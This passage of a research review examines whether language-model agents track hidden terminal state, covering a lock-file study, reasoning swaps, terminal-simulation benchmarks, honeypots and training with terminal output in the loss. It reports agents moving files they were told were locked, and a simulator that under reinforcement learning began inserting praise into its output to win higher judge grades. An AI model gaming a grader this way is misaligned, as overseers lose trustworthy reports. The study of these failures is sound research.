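If the direct agent's only problem were that it didn't know the locks, giving it the locks should fix its commands. The researchers tested this by inserting different texts before the next command in the 400 saved histories. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Text before the command | Attempts | At a locked file | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21 | 49% |
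| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

These rates aren't comparable with the 22.8% because the histories start at the third turn and come from agents that reasoned. With the table, the model answered every question about the locks correctly, yet almost a third of its attempts were on files the table listed as locked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 40% to 16% with the table and to 4% with its own reasoning.

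With the table, Qwen3-8B's safe attempts rose from 22 to 69, and its `stat` calls fell from 155 to 18. The agent checked less and acted more, which produced more correct moves but also more violations. Reasoning must therefore supply something besides the facts. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that it connects the state to the commands the task allows.

### Swapping the reasoning

Another experiment tested whether Qwen3-8B's commands follow its written reasoning. It used pairs of histories in which the same file is locked in one version and unlocked in the other, and swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. In 114 pairs where the lock never changed during the history, the agent with its own reasoning moved the file 45 times when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file 43 times. With the reasoning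 held fixed, changing the history affected the move in at most two pairs.

The toggled pairs are the study's cleanest behavioural test of updating. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3-8B, now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
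| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B had 122 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B had 303. Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, so their commands followed the outdated value. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file more often when it was unlocked. In Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning removed most of the unsafe moves but didn't increase the safe ones, so it isn't clear that the model used the new value.

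Changing only the explicit statements about the lock had far less effect than swapping the whole text. It changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair across both models. In one case, the edited reasoning listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still included "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan in the reasoning than on the fact behind that plan.

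Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct update either. In another test, the agent's note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a toggle locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes present and in 10 with them removed. With both notes and reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. All 21 histories contained an earlier toggle of the same file, and in 11 of them the model wrote that the file had toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with the command it followed cut these errors from 26 to 13, so the model had apparently been confusing identically worded announcements.

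### Where the answer and the command come from

Patching can show whether the answer and the command depend on the same activations. The researchers ended the same history with either the question about the lock or the prompt for a command, then copied activations from the version in which the file is locked into the version in which it isn't.

At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, patching the history after the stated lock recovered 0.57 of the difference in the command but almost none of the difference in the answer. The answer depended mostly on the tokens of the question, and patching those recovered up to 0.72 of its difference. One explanation is that the model looks up the lock when the question names the file, while the command relies on information already spread over the history. But the command prompt doesn't name the file, so the test may partly measure that difference between the two endings.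 The results still show that correcting the activations behind the answer doesn't necessarily correct the command.

The researchers wanted to study correct updating in the toggled pairs, but the direct answer and the direct command both clearly followed the current lock in no Qwen3-8B pairs and only three of 303 Qwen3.5-9B pairs. They therefore patched pairs in which both followed the opening value. In Qwen3-8B, patching the history recovered 0.81 of the difference in the command, and patching only the tokens of the toggle announcement recovered 0.33. The opening value had therefore reached the line that should have reversed it, but the model still used it unreversed. Because these pairs were selected for failure, they can't show how a successful update would work.

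In the same experiments, a logistic probe at the last token of the state question classified the file as locked or unlocked with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but the direction it found had little effect on the answer. Patching along that direction recovered at most 0.02 of the difference in the answer between the locked and unlocked versions, whereas patching along the average difference in activations between the two versions recovered most of it.

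### Copying, updating and the limits of the task

When Qwen3-8B answers directly, it has a good mechanism for finding the last written value but a poor one for updating that value when a later event requires it. This can look like state tracking in any test where the last written value is usually still current. The login-session study allows a similar shortcut, because finding the latest login or logout is often enough to determine the state.

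A toggle is an unusually hard update for such a short one. It doesn't state the new value, so a model has to find the old value and reverse it. But after `mv new.conf app.conf`, the correct port is still in the text, and the model only has to look in the right place. A model that fails on toggles may therefore still handle ordinary file commands.

The researchers ran the full set of experiments on only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, both from one developer. Reasoning also reduced violations in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the researchers measured only behaviour there. The environment has four files and one kind of hidden change. The models were also further trained as chat assistants, so the results provide little evidence about next-token training on its own. The closest case is the untuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which had a violation rate of 33% with direct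 commands and 32% when allowed to reason. It wrote almost no reasoning on most turns when its history contained only commands, so this comparison isn't a fair test of whether reasoning helps it.

### The same gap in larger models

Supplying the state is also not enough for a much larger Qwen model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a project plan in which each step should happen once. The user then asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and mentioned finished ones again. With ten steps and no reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of episodes without an error. A checklist that was always accurate raised this to 55%, and a line stating what the state implied, such as that a step was already done, raised it to 84%. That fits the editing experiment, in which changing a fact had little effect as long as the conclusion stayed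 the same.

Reasoning narrowed the gap there too. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of the same episodes with or without the checklist. With reasoning and an explicit rule against repeating steps, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all 32 of its episodes from the transcript alone, compared with 11 without reasoning. A capable model that reasons may therefore not need a separate record of the state in a task of this size.

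A study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is less conclusive. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model walk through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They decoded its position and other facts from its activations, then estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best action given those facts. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the decoded position became less accurate. But the estimate relies on a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning, when guessing among the four possible actions would get 25%. Their swap experiment provides stronger evidence. Transplanting reasoning from another decision redirected the action, while editing the activations had limited effect. The prompt always showed the whole grid, so the study does not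 test memory for hidden changes.

Larger models can also diagnose a hidden problem in writing and still respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 in a simulated supply chain. Each model identified 84 to 88% of hidden failures, such as a congested port, but two of the four still ended with higher costs than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign. However, choosing how much stock to buy is hard even for someone who knows the state, so this gap between diagnosis and action is different from trying to move a file marked as locked.

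*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference for old values in simple reassignments. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 repeated an earlier value of the right variable. The probe results differ from those of the lock study. When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, a probe still gave the current one an average probability above 80%. This is probably because the text in these tests states the new value and the model has to select it, whereas the lock task requires the model to compute a value that no line contains. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B, though the method needs a program that can already identify the current value.

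Bigger models handle plain reassignment far better. When 256 old values came before the current one, GPT-4o gave an outdated value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Bigger models do worse on long chains of dependent changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items around 16 slots, including some operations the model should ignore because they failed or happened in a test branch. With written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right item in 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Claude's other attempts ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when given the final contents of the slots.

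This is almost the reverse of the direct agent's problem with the lock table. The large models had no difficulty using a correct state, but they failed to compute one. Their errors did not necessarily come from copying. Thirteen of Opus 4.8's answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but each slot's contents change so often that almost any wrong answer would do so. In one log, Opus 4.8 worked backwards correctly through 210 changes and then misread a single exchange. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* used long swap sequences to show that newer models still have this difficulty.

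## How well models predict what a terminal will print

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave asked it to act as a Linux terminal. ChatGPT listed some directories, and Degrave created a file with some text in it and then read it back (Hackaday, *a vm in an ai*, 2022). Willison (2022), linking to Degrave's post "Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT", called the results "surprisingly realistic".

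ChatGPT had no real file to read, only the command to create it, so it could print the right contents by copying them from earlier in the conversation. If Degrave had then moved a second file over the first, as in line 6 of the nine-command session, copying the text beside the file's name would have given the first file's contents, which were out of date.

A *terminal world model* is a language model that predicts what the terminal will print, given the session so far and a new command. Its predictions can show that it is consistent with the system state, but not how it arrived at them.

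### Decoys for intruders

Security researchers use simulated shells as *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract intruders so that defenders can study them. Conventional shell honeypots such as Cowrie answer from hand-written rules and a fake file system. A language model can also answer commands that nobody wrote a rule for, and there is no real shell behind it to break into. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these systems, dates the first shell honeypot built on a language model to 2024. It also lists, for that year, a honeypot with a component for tracking system state and a study of where simulated shells fall short.

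Intruders can expose a decoy system by finding a contradiction in its output. *LLMHoney* (2025) warns that a model might "forget" that an intruder created a file and report that it doesn't exist. The system therefore writes the known state into the prompt, and in the paper's tests the output stayed consistent with it. *HoneyGPT* (2024) has the model assess how each command affects the operating system, and drops less important parts of the history when a session gets long. This is risky because an old command that printed nothing can look unimportant until someone reads the file it changed.

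Some errors in predicting terminal output are not failures to track the system's state. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 played a remote server. The model did better on simple commands than on complex ones, and it had trouble giving the correct date and time. But the date may not appear in the transcript, so a model can get it wrong even if it has correctly tracked the effects of every command. A fair test of state tracking has to separate these errors from tracking failures.

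### What counts as a correct prediction

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built AgentWorldBench, a test that makes this distinction. They had AI agents work through tasks from existing benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. The model being tested reads a session up to some point, along with the agent's next action, and predicts the environment's response. The benchmark has 2,170 of these predictions across seven kinds of environment, including 354 for terminals. The researchers took the first turn, the last turn and three in between from each terminal session, then kept a random half of all these turns.

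The grading rules for terminals depend on where the information comes from.

| Content | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the session | must match the real output exactly | the contents of a file written earlier in the session, the result of a calculation |
| On the machine beforehand | right format and plausible | a directory that no command has listed, the version of an installed program |
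| Runtime details | right format and a sensible range | times, process numbers, download speeds |

Both outputs in the nine-command session belong in the first row. The list must contain only `app.conf`, and the port must be 443. If the user then printed a system file that no earlier command had shown, any plausible contents would be acceptable.

A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real output and grades it from 1 to 5 on five criteria. *Format* covers the layout, including the shell's prompt. *Factuality* covers whether the content is correct under the rules above, and *Consistency* covers whether it fits everything that happened earlier. *Realism* covers whether the commands behave and look as they would on a real machine, and *Quality* covers whether the output is complete without being too long. The final score is the average of the five grades, rescaled so that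 the maximum is 100.

Zuo and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was the best of three candidates at telling real output from simulated output. The other two graded less strictly but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

Even so, a high total is weak evidence of state tracking, because the system state mainly affects two of the five grades, Factuality and Consistency. Suppose a model wrongly prints `port=80` in line 9. It might get 1 for each of those two grades, 5 for Format and 4 for each of the others (these grades are invented but reasonable). The average is 3, or 50 out of 100 if all 1s count as zero. A model could therefore get the one fact that matters wrong and still score close to the best models' averages.

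### The terminal scores

The judged scores in the table are for terminal sessions only. The last two columns give the percentage of cases passed in a separate set of checks, described below. Zuo and colleagues trained the two Qwen-AgentWorld models to simulate environments, starting from the Qwen3.5 models of the same size.

| Model | Judged score | Errors reproduced | Consistent with earlier changes |
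|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.30 | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 53.96 | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.13 | 50.0% | 28.0% |

Small differences in the judged scores may be noise. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of systems on the same 354 predictions, and the standard errors of the estimated differences were about one point. By that standard, the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld could be due to chance. The 2.4-point gain from training at 397 billion parameters is only a little clearer, but the 7.8-point gain at 35 billion is much too large to be noise.

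Two newer models do not stand out. Long and colleagues measured 55.76 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 60.65 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the benchmark's standard prompt. Most of DeepSeek's lead comes from grades that have little to do with tracking system state. It scored 77 on Format, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and 67 on Consistency, compared with 65. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

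The models wrote out reasoning before predicting wherever they could, so none of these scores measures what a model can do in a single pass. Across 32 terminal turns, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote "Wait!" in its reasoning an average of 16.9 times per turn as it went back to recheck something. In one session, it had to predict the output of `wc -c`, which counts bytes, for a file whose contents it had seen several turns earlier. It counted the text character by character, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53.

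In another session, the agent requested data from a local web server and piped the reply into a JSON formatter. The model correctly inferred that the server wasn't running, reasoning that it had never started because Node.js was missing. It therefore predicted that the request would fail without a message and the formatter would report an error about empty input. The lock study found that the same model can behave very differently when it has to answer directly, a condition the benchmark doesn't test.

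The prompt also includes instructions to keep track of working directories, variables and file changes, with the example that `cat file.txt` should fail after `rm file.txt`. A model reading a shell transcript during ordinary training gets no such instructions.

### Checks by program

An appendix to *Qwen-AgentWorld* offers a better measure of state tracking. Zuo and colleagues looked for turns whose correct output depends on an earlier change, such as when the agent reads a file it wrote or uses a variable it set. For each turn, they wrote a small program to check whether the prediction was consistent with that change. The last column of the table covers these turns.

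Claude Opus 4.6 passed 56.1% of the test cases, the highest share of any model tested. Strong models from the first half of 2026 therefore failed more than two in five of these cases, even with written reasoning and instructions to track the state. Some of the failures may not be tracking errors, since a model might track a script's contents correctly and still miscalculate what the script prints.

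The test is also small. Every percentage reported for this column is consistent with a set of 82 cases. If that is the size, Claude Opus 4.6 is four cases ahead of Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, and training raised the 35-billion-parameter model from 23 cases to 38 and the larger one from 35 to 42. The smaller model's gain is probably real, but the larger model's is uncertain.

GPT-5.4 scores four points lower than Qwen-AgentWorld-397B with the judge, but slightly higher on consistency and much higher on reproducing errors. One likely reason is that Qwen-AgentWorld was rewarded in training for good grades on the judge's five criteria, which would help it more with the judge than with the programs.

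These checks are less independent than the word "exact" implies, though. The researchers kept only the checks whose results matched the judge's grades, and used a language model to catch wrong answers that the programs had marked correct.

### What the training changed

Qwen-AgentWorld's training had three stages. The first was next-token training on recorded sessions and specialist texts, without written reasoning. The second used 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason about the next state before predicting it. The third was reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward based on a judge's grades and 10% on automated checks.

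In the first stage, the loss used only 5 to 10% of the tokens in turns whose output just repeats the words of the action. The turn for a silent command would probably fall into this group, because it shows little more than the command and a new prompt. Tokens left out of the loss stay in the context, so the model can still learn that an `mv` mattered when a later output depends on it.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for output that a judge rated highly, and the model began to insert praise into its simulated output, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. The checking programs were one remedy, because praise has no effect on them.

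Over 440 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller model's average Consistency grade across all environments rose from 2.81 to 3.10, the largest gain of the five grades. Most of that gain took about 250 steps, while most of the gain in Format took about 90. Zuo and colleagues take this as a sign that tracking changes across turns is a deeper skill than formatting.

The researchers also tested whether learning to simulate terminals helps with other environments. They used reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone to train an in-house 35-billion-parameter model that had no previous training as a simulator. Within 100 steps, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering tools, from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to other tools. The researchers conclude that the model learned general knowledge about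 how environments respond to actions.

Better state tracking may explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. The improvements appeared within the first ten steps and were as large for web search, which involves hardly any files to track, as for software engineering. The model may have learned how to lay out a response and how much detail scores well with the judge. The internal model also started well below the released Qwen3.5-35B, which scores 46.13 on terminals without any of this training. If the two evaluations used the same questions, 100 steps of terminal training brought the internal model roughly level with the released one on terminals, although it ended far ahead on software engineering.

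Training the same internal model on prediction also made it a better agent. It solved 39.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3%, after reinforcement learning on single predictions with no practice at using tools. When it predicted a command's effect in its reasoning, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting a recipient. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing would not help, because the server checks recipients before it considers routing. The untrained model assumed the opposite order and ran out of time. Making the correct prediction required knowing how the mail server works, but it didn't require remembering a hidden change.

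### Writing the state down

Long and colleagues built a simulator that keeps a written record of the machine's state. For example, when an agent silently deletes a file, the simulator has to record the deletion so that a later `cat` of that file produces an error.

The Trace2Env system needs no training. A language model first reads recorded sessions and compiles a *worldbook*, a set of rules and examples describing how this kind of environment behaves. The one for terminals comes from 20 sessions. During a simulation, a second model acts as the machine. It can consult the worldbook, a log of the session so far, and a record of the current state that includes known files, installed programs and the working directory. For each command, it proposes an output and a list of changes to the record. A conventional program checks the changes against the declared types and rules before saving them.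 If a file isn't in the record, the system treats it as unknown instead of assuming it doesn't exist.

On the terminal part of AgentWorldBench, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 55.76 to 65.42 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 60.65 to 64.12. When Long and colleagues removed parts of the system, the results suggested a different explanation for these gains than the obvious one, which is that models lose track of state in their activations and do better when they can write it down.

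| System, with GPT-5.6-Sol | Terminal score |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 55.76 |
| Standard prompt with the worldbook pasted in | 59.07 |
| Trace2Env without a worldbook or state record | 60.14 |
| Trace2Env without the state record | 63.91 |
| Trace2Env, repeated for this comparison | 64.89 |

Removing the state record lowered the score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the record accounts for perhaps a tenth of the improvement and possibly none of it. With DeepSeek, pasting the worldbook into an ordinary prompt scored 65.24, slightly higher than the full system. Examples from other sessions helped more than the state record. In one case, an agent typed a long script into the terminal, and the simulator had to show the `>` that bash prints before each continued line. No such line had appeared earlier in the session, but three sessions in the worldbook contained examples.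 The prediction scored 90, compared with 30 for the standard prompt.

In another case, the agent installs the Python package pandas, and the real output lists two other packages that pandas needs. The prediction made with the standard prompt omitted both, while the one made with Trace2Env listed them correctly. Long and colleagues credit Trace2Env's state record, which showed that neither package was installed yet. But Trace2Env had retrieved a session in which installing pandas also installed these same two packages, so that example alone may have been enough to get the prediction right.

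These results are limited evidence about state that exists only in a model's activations, because every system received the complete real transcript before each prediction. A model without the written record could still look back at an old `rm` or work through the history in its reasoning. The test therefore compares using a written record with rereading the transcript. The model also writes the record itself, so the record can contain its mistakes, and an inaccurate record may hide how much an accurate one would help.

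A more precise test would give the model the machine's true file tree before each prediction, much as Mouseli and Moayedi supplied an accurate table of locks. The rise in score would show how many errors come from not knowing the state, though it wouldn't show what the activations contain.

### When the simulator believes itself

In AgentWorldBench, the model always continues from real output, so its mistakes can't build up. They can in a running simulation, where each prediction becomes part of the transcript. Long and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent completed tasks in a simulated version of the game, and the researchers then replayed its commands in the real one.

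When the simulator was a model with an ordinary prompt, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks, but its commands worked in only 3% of the replays. With Trace2Env, it succeeded in 88% of the simulated tasks and its commands worked in 85% of the replays, close to the 93% the agent achieved in the real game. The difference between the simulators was smaller in SciWorld, a game of science experiments, where 45% of replays succeeded with the prompted model and 60% with Trace2Env.

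One ALFWorld task was to place two boxes of tissues on a coffee table. The agent typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`, which isn't a valid command in the real game. The prompted simulator output that the box was now on the table. From then on, it treated the agent's hands as empty, let the agent pick up another box, and reported the task complete. Trace2Env output that nothing had happened and continued to list the box as carried. The agent then asked for help, learned that the command was `move`, and finished the task.

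In this episode, the prompted simulator kept track of earlier events but applied the wrong rule to one command. Its later output followed from that mistake, so it was consistent with its own transcript but not with the real game. Nobody could have spotted this kind of mistake in Degrave's virtual machine, because there was no real machine to compare it with. A simulated shell that never contradicts itself may therefore be tracking a state that the commands would not have produced on a real machine.

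### One command at a time

Predicting each command's effect is a different skill from remembering those effects, and Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) tested prediction alone in *ShIOEnv*. They generated commands for 86 Linux programs and ran each command in a small virtual machine, reset to the same snapshot every time. For each command, they recorded the printed output and a *patch*, a structured list of what changed on the machine. When `mv` prints nothing, the patch still contains the file's old and new locations, so a model that predicts the patch has to state the hidden change.

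They then trained CodeT5, a model with only 220 million parameters, on 500,000 of these examples and tested it on 357 commands from real attackers' sessions.

| System | Exact match | Overlap with the true patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.165 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.247 | 0.570 |
| CodeT5, random arguments | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| CodeT5, arguments that follow each command's grammar | 0.457 | 0.578 |

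CodeT5, a small model trained on the task, produced more exact matches than the larger GPT models, which were only prompted, but it barely beat GPT-4.1-mini at predicting changes. The GPT models were still fairly small and are now old, so we can infer little about current models from this comparison. The task also favours CodeT5, which could learn one machine's files from half a million examples, while the GPT models had only a written description of the machine.

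Ragsdale and Boppana's scores depended heavily on their choice of training data. Random arguments often produce the same error message, whatever the rest of the command contains. They measured how often removing arguments changes the result. In `uname -a -s -r`, for example, the last two options do nothing, because `-a` already prints everything. Keeping only examples in which most removals changed the result raised the exact-match score to 0.482 and the patch score to 0.631. Examples in which every part of the command matters seem to teach a model more about what commands do.

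Two outputs can count as an "exact" match here even if their numbers differ, because the researchers replaced each number with a placeholder before comparing them. They did this so that differences in times or process numbers would not count as errors, but it also means that `port=80` and `port=443` would count as identical. AgentWorldBench's rules suit questions about state better because they accept a plausible number only where the session doesn't determine the exact one.

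The larger limitation is the reset after every command, which means a model could score perfectly without remembering any earlier line. Ragsdale and Boppana suggest that a future system could apply each predicted patch to a description of the machine and use the updated description for the next command. That would again keep the state in text that a program can inspect.

### A terminal made of video

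*Neural Computers* takes nearly the opposite approach by trying to put the whole machine inside the network. The model neither runs commands nor predicts text. It produces a video of a terminal screen, and the design calls for a *runtime state*, a set of numbers inside the model that plays the role of the computer's memory:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, u_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim G(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen image and $u_t$ is the user's input. $F$ updates the runtime state $h$, and $G$ generates the next image from $h$. Once a silent `mv` has scrolled off the screen, only $h$ can hold its effect, so over long sessions such a model would have to carry the state forward, as a recurrent network must.

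The working prototype is far from that. It adapts an existing video generator, Wan2.1, and trains it on clips of about five seconds. The model receives the first frame of each clip and a written description, which may be a script of everything the user types, and generates the rest without further input. Because the clips are so short, a hidden change has little time to affect what appears later.

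In the pictures generated for scripted sessions, 54% of the characters were right and 31% of the lines matched exactly, as measured by text-recognition software. The untrained video generator scored 3% and 1%. On recordings of real sessions, the pictures were much more accurate when the description spelled out the text on the screen than when it gave a general summary.

Arithmetic is a simple test of whether the model computes anything. In clips of someone typing a sum into Python, the model displayed the right answer for 4 problems out of 100. Rewriting the description raised this to 83, but the new description may have included the answer, as about half of the training descriptions for such clips did. The researchers therefore treat the improvement as evidence that the model can draw an answer it has been given, not that it can calculate one.

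A test of the runtime state would need longer sessions. The user could move one file over another, clear the screen, and print the remaining file. The description would give only the keystrokes as they happen. A prototype that gets a third of its lines right would probably fail for reasons unrelated to memory, so for now its errors are weak evidence about whether a network can learn to keep track of a machine's state.

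## What changes when terminal output is part of the training loss

Most of the experiments so far looked for state in the activations or answers of trained models. Changing the training comes closer to testing what causes a model to track state. If learning to predict terminal output makes a model track the machine's state, then adding that output to the loss, while keeping the model and tasks the same, should improve its tracking. Several groups have tried something like this since 2025, but they wanted better agents and mainly measured task success and prediction error.

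### Two meanings of "trained on transcripts"

In pretraining, every token of a transcript normally counts towards the loss, so the model learns to predict both the commands and the terminal output. In agent training, developers usually apply *loss masking*, which limits the loss to the tokens the agent wrote. The model still reads the terminal output as context.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a training guide, treats excluding tool results from the loss as non-negotiable, because a model trained to predict them may start inventing them instead of calling the tool. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains agents to query databases and masks the returned rows so that the model learns how to inspect a database instead of memorising its contents.

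If terminal output is masked from the loss, a developer can train a model on a million terminal sessions without training it to predict any of that output. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Rosas, 2026) distinguishes a model of what the environment returns, given the agent's actions, from a model of what the agent does, given what it observes. Masked training teaches only the second, while pretraining on whole transcripts teaches both.

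Leaving terminal output out of the loss can make a model worse at predicting that output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded from a stronger model, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. The fine-tuned model predicted the output of new sessions worse than the original model when the loss covered only the agent's tokens, and better when the loss also covered terminal output.

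Masking terminal output doesn't remove every incentive to track state. The right command often depends on an earlier one that printed nothing. For example, a path that worked before `cd site` may fail after it. The loss on the later command also trains the layers that read the earlier text. But an agent can avoid much of this tracking by running `ls` first, as the agents in the lock study did with `stat`.

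### Adding the output to reinforcement learning

ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, adds the terminal's output to the loss during reinforcement learning. It builds on a common method called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at each task, here 16, and tests mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Training then raises the probability of what the agent wrote in successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones. When all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from them, however much the terminal printed. ECHO's loss is

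$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}'}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all tokens in the terminal's messages, and $\mathcal{O}'$ is the same set without the warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.05 in the main runs. The model already processes the output tokens as context, so the extra term requires no new sessions or second pass through the network.

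Shrivastava and colleagues trained models for 500 steps with and without the loss term for terminal output. They then measured how well each model predicted the output in 2,168 sessions recorded from a different model, Qwen3-32B. This is a fairer test than using each model's own sessions, where a model could lower its loss by running only commands with predictable output.

For Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy on output tokens fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on unfamiliar ones. The geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 75% to 93% on the familiar tasks and from 63% to 73% on the unfamiliar ones. GRPO alone barely changed the cross-entropy.

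The table gives the success rates of matched runs. TerminalBench-2.0 is a public benchmark of 89 hard terminal tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Starting model | Familiar tasks, GRPO | Familiar tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert sessions | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
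| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The benchmark result is most convincing for Qwen3-14B, which succeeded in 48 of 445 attempts with ECHO and 23 without it. Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of that gain. Qwen3-8B also ran out of time in 9.0% of its attempts with ECHO and 19.8% without it, so it may have improved partly by working faster.

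Zhang and colleagues also tried ECHO, starting from their own models fine-tuned on agent sessions with terminal output masked from the loss, and found no clear benefit on the same benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9.6% of attempts after ECHO and 12.3% after plain GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 5.9% after ECHO and 5.6% after GRPO. Their shorter runs, at 135 steps, may be part of the reason, but the fine-tuned model in the table also hardly gained on TerminalBench-2.0. The extra loss may mainly help models that have seen few agent sessions, by teaching them what such sessions look like.

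Task success is a poor guide to how well a model predicts terminal output. GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's success on familiar tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but the model predicted output about as well as before.

### Learning from output alone

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model for up to 100 more steps without the reward, using terminal output alone. The agent still ran commands but received no signal about whether an attempt had succeeded.

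Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks, by 5.2 on a mixed set of unfamiliar terminal tasks, and by 3.8 on tasks like those in the model's earlier training. It fell by 3.9 on a fourth set, OpenThoughts-TBLite. These are the best changes the researchers found for each set, which makes the gains look larger. On all but the familiar tasks, they had to discard sessions containing malformed commands because the model could otherwise learn to predict its own failures.

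They suspect the difference comes from what the output shows. A failing Python script prints an error pointing to the faulty line, whereas the tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite depend more on files, settings and processes that the output seldom shows. If they are right, training on output helped where the text already showed the relevant state and failed where the agent had to infer it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fully account for the gain on the mixed set, which includes system administration.

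The amount of training on terminal output matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on the output in another model's sessions, it solved no benchmark tasks. It also solved none when they trained it on commands first and then on output. They used a higher learning rate and many more steps.

Too high a weight on the output term also causes trouble during ECHO. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed into sessions whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task. The collapse probably came through the parameters shared between predicting output and choosing commands, since the output term takes the commands as given and doesn't directly reward the agent for choosing ones with predictable output. A collapsed agent would have a very low loss on its own sessions, but that wouldn't be evidence that it understands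 the machine's state.

### What else could lower the loss

As an earlier section showed, the argument that good prediction requires tracking the state holds for a perfect predictor, but not for one that is merely improving. Shrivastava and colleagues measured only loss and behaviour, not activations.

The size of the improvement doesn't show whether the model tracks system state. In the port example from the first section, one token in a hundred depended on a silent command, and tracking the move lowered the average cross-entropy by only about 0.04. On ECHO's unfamiliar tasks, the drop was 0.14. If real sessions resemble the example, tracking can explain only a small part of that drop. The rest would have to come from something else, such as learning the layout of file listings or the wording of common errors, which could also explain the whole drop.

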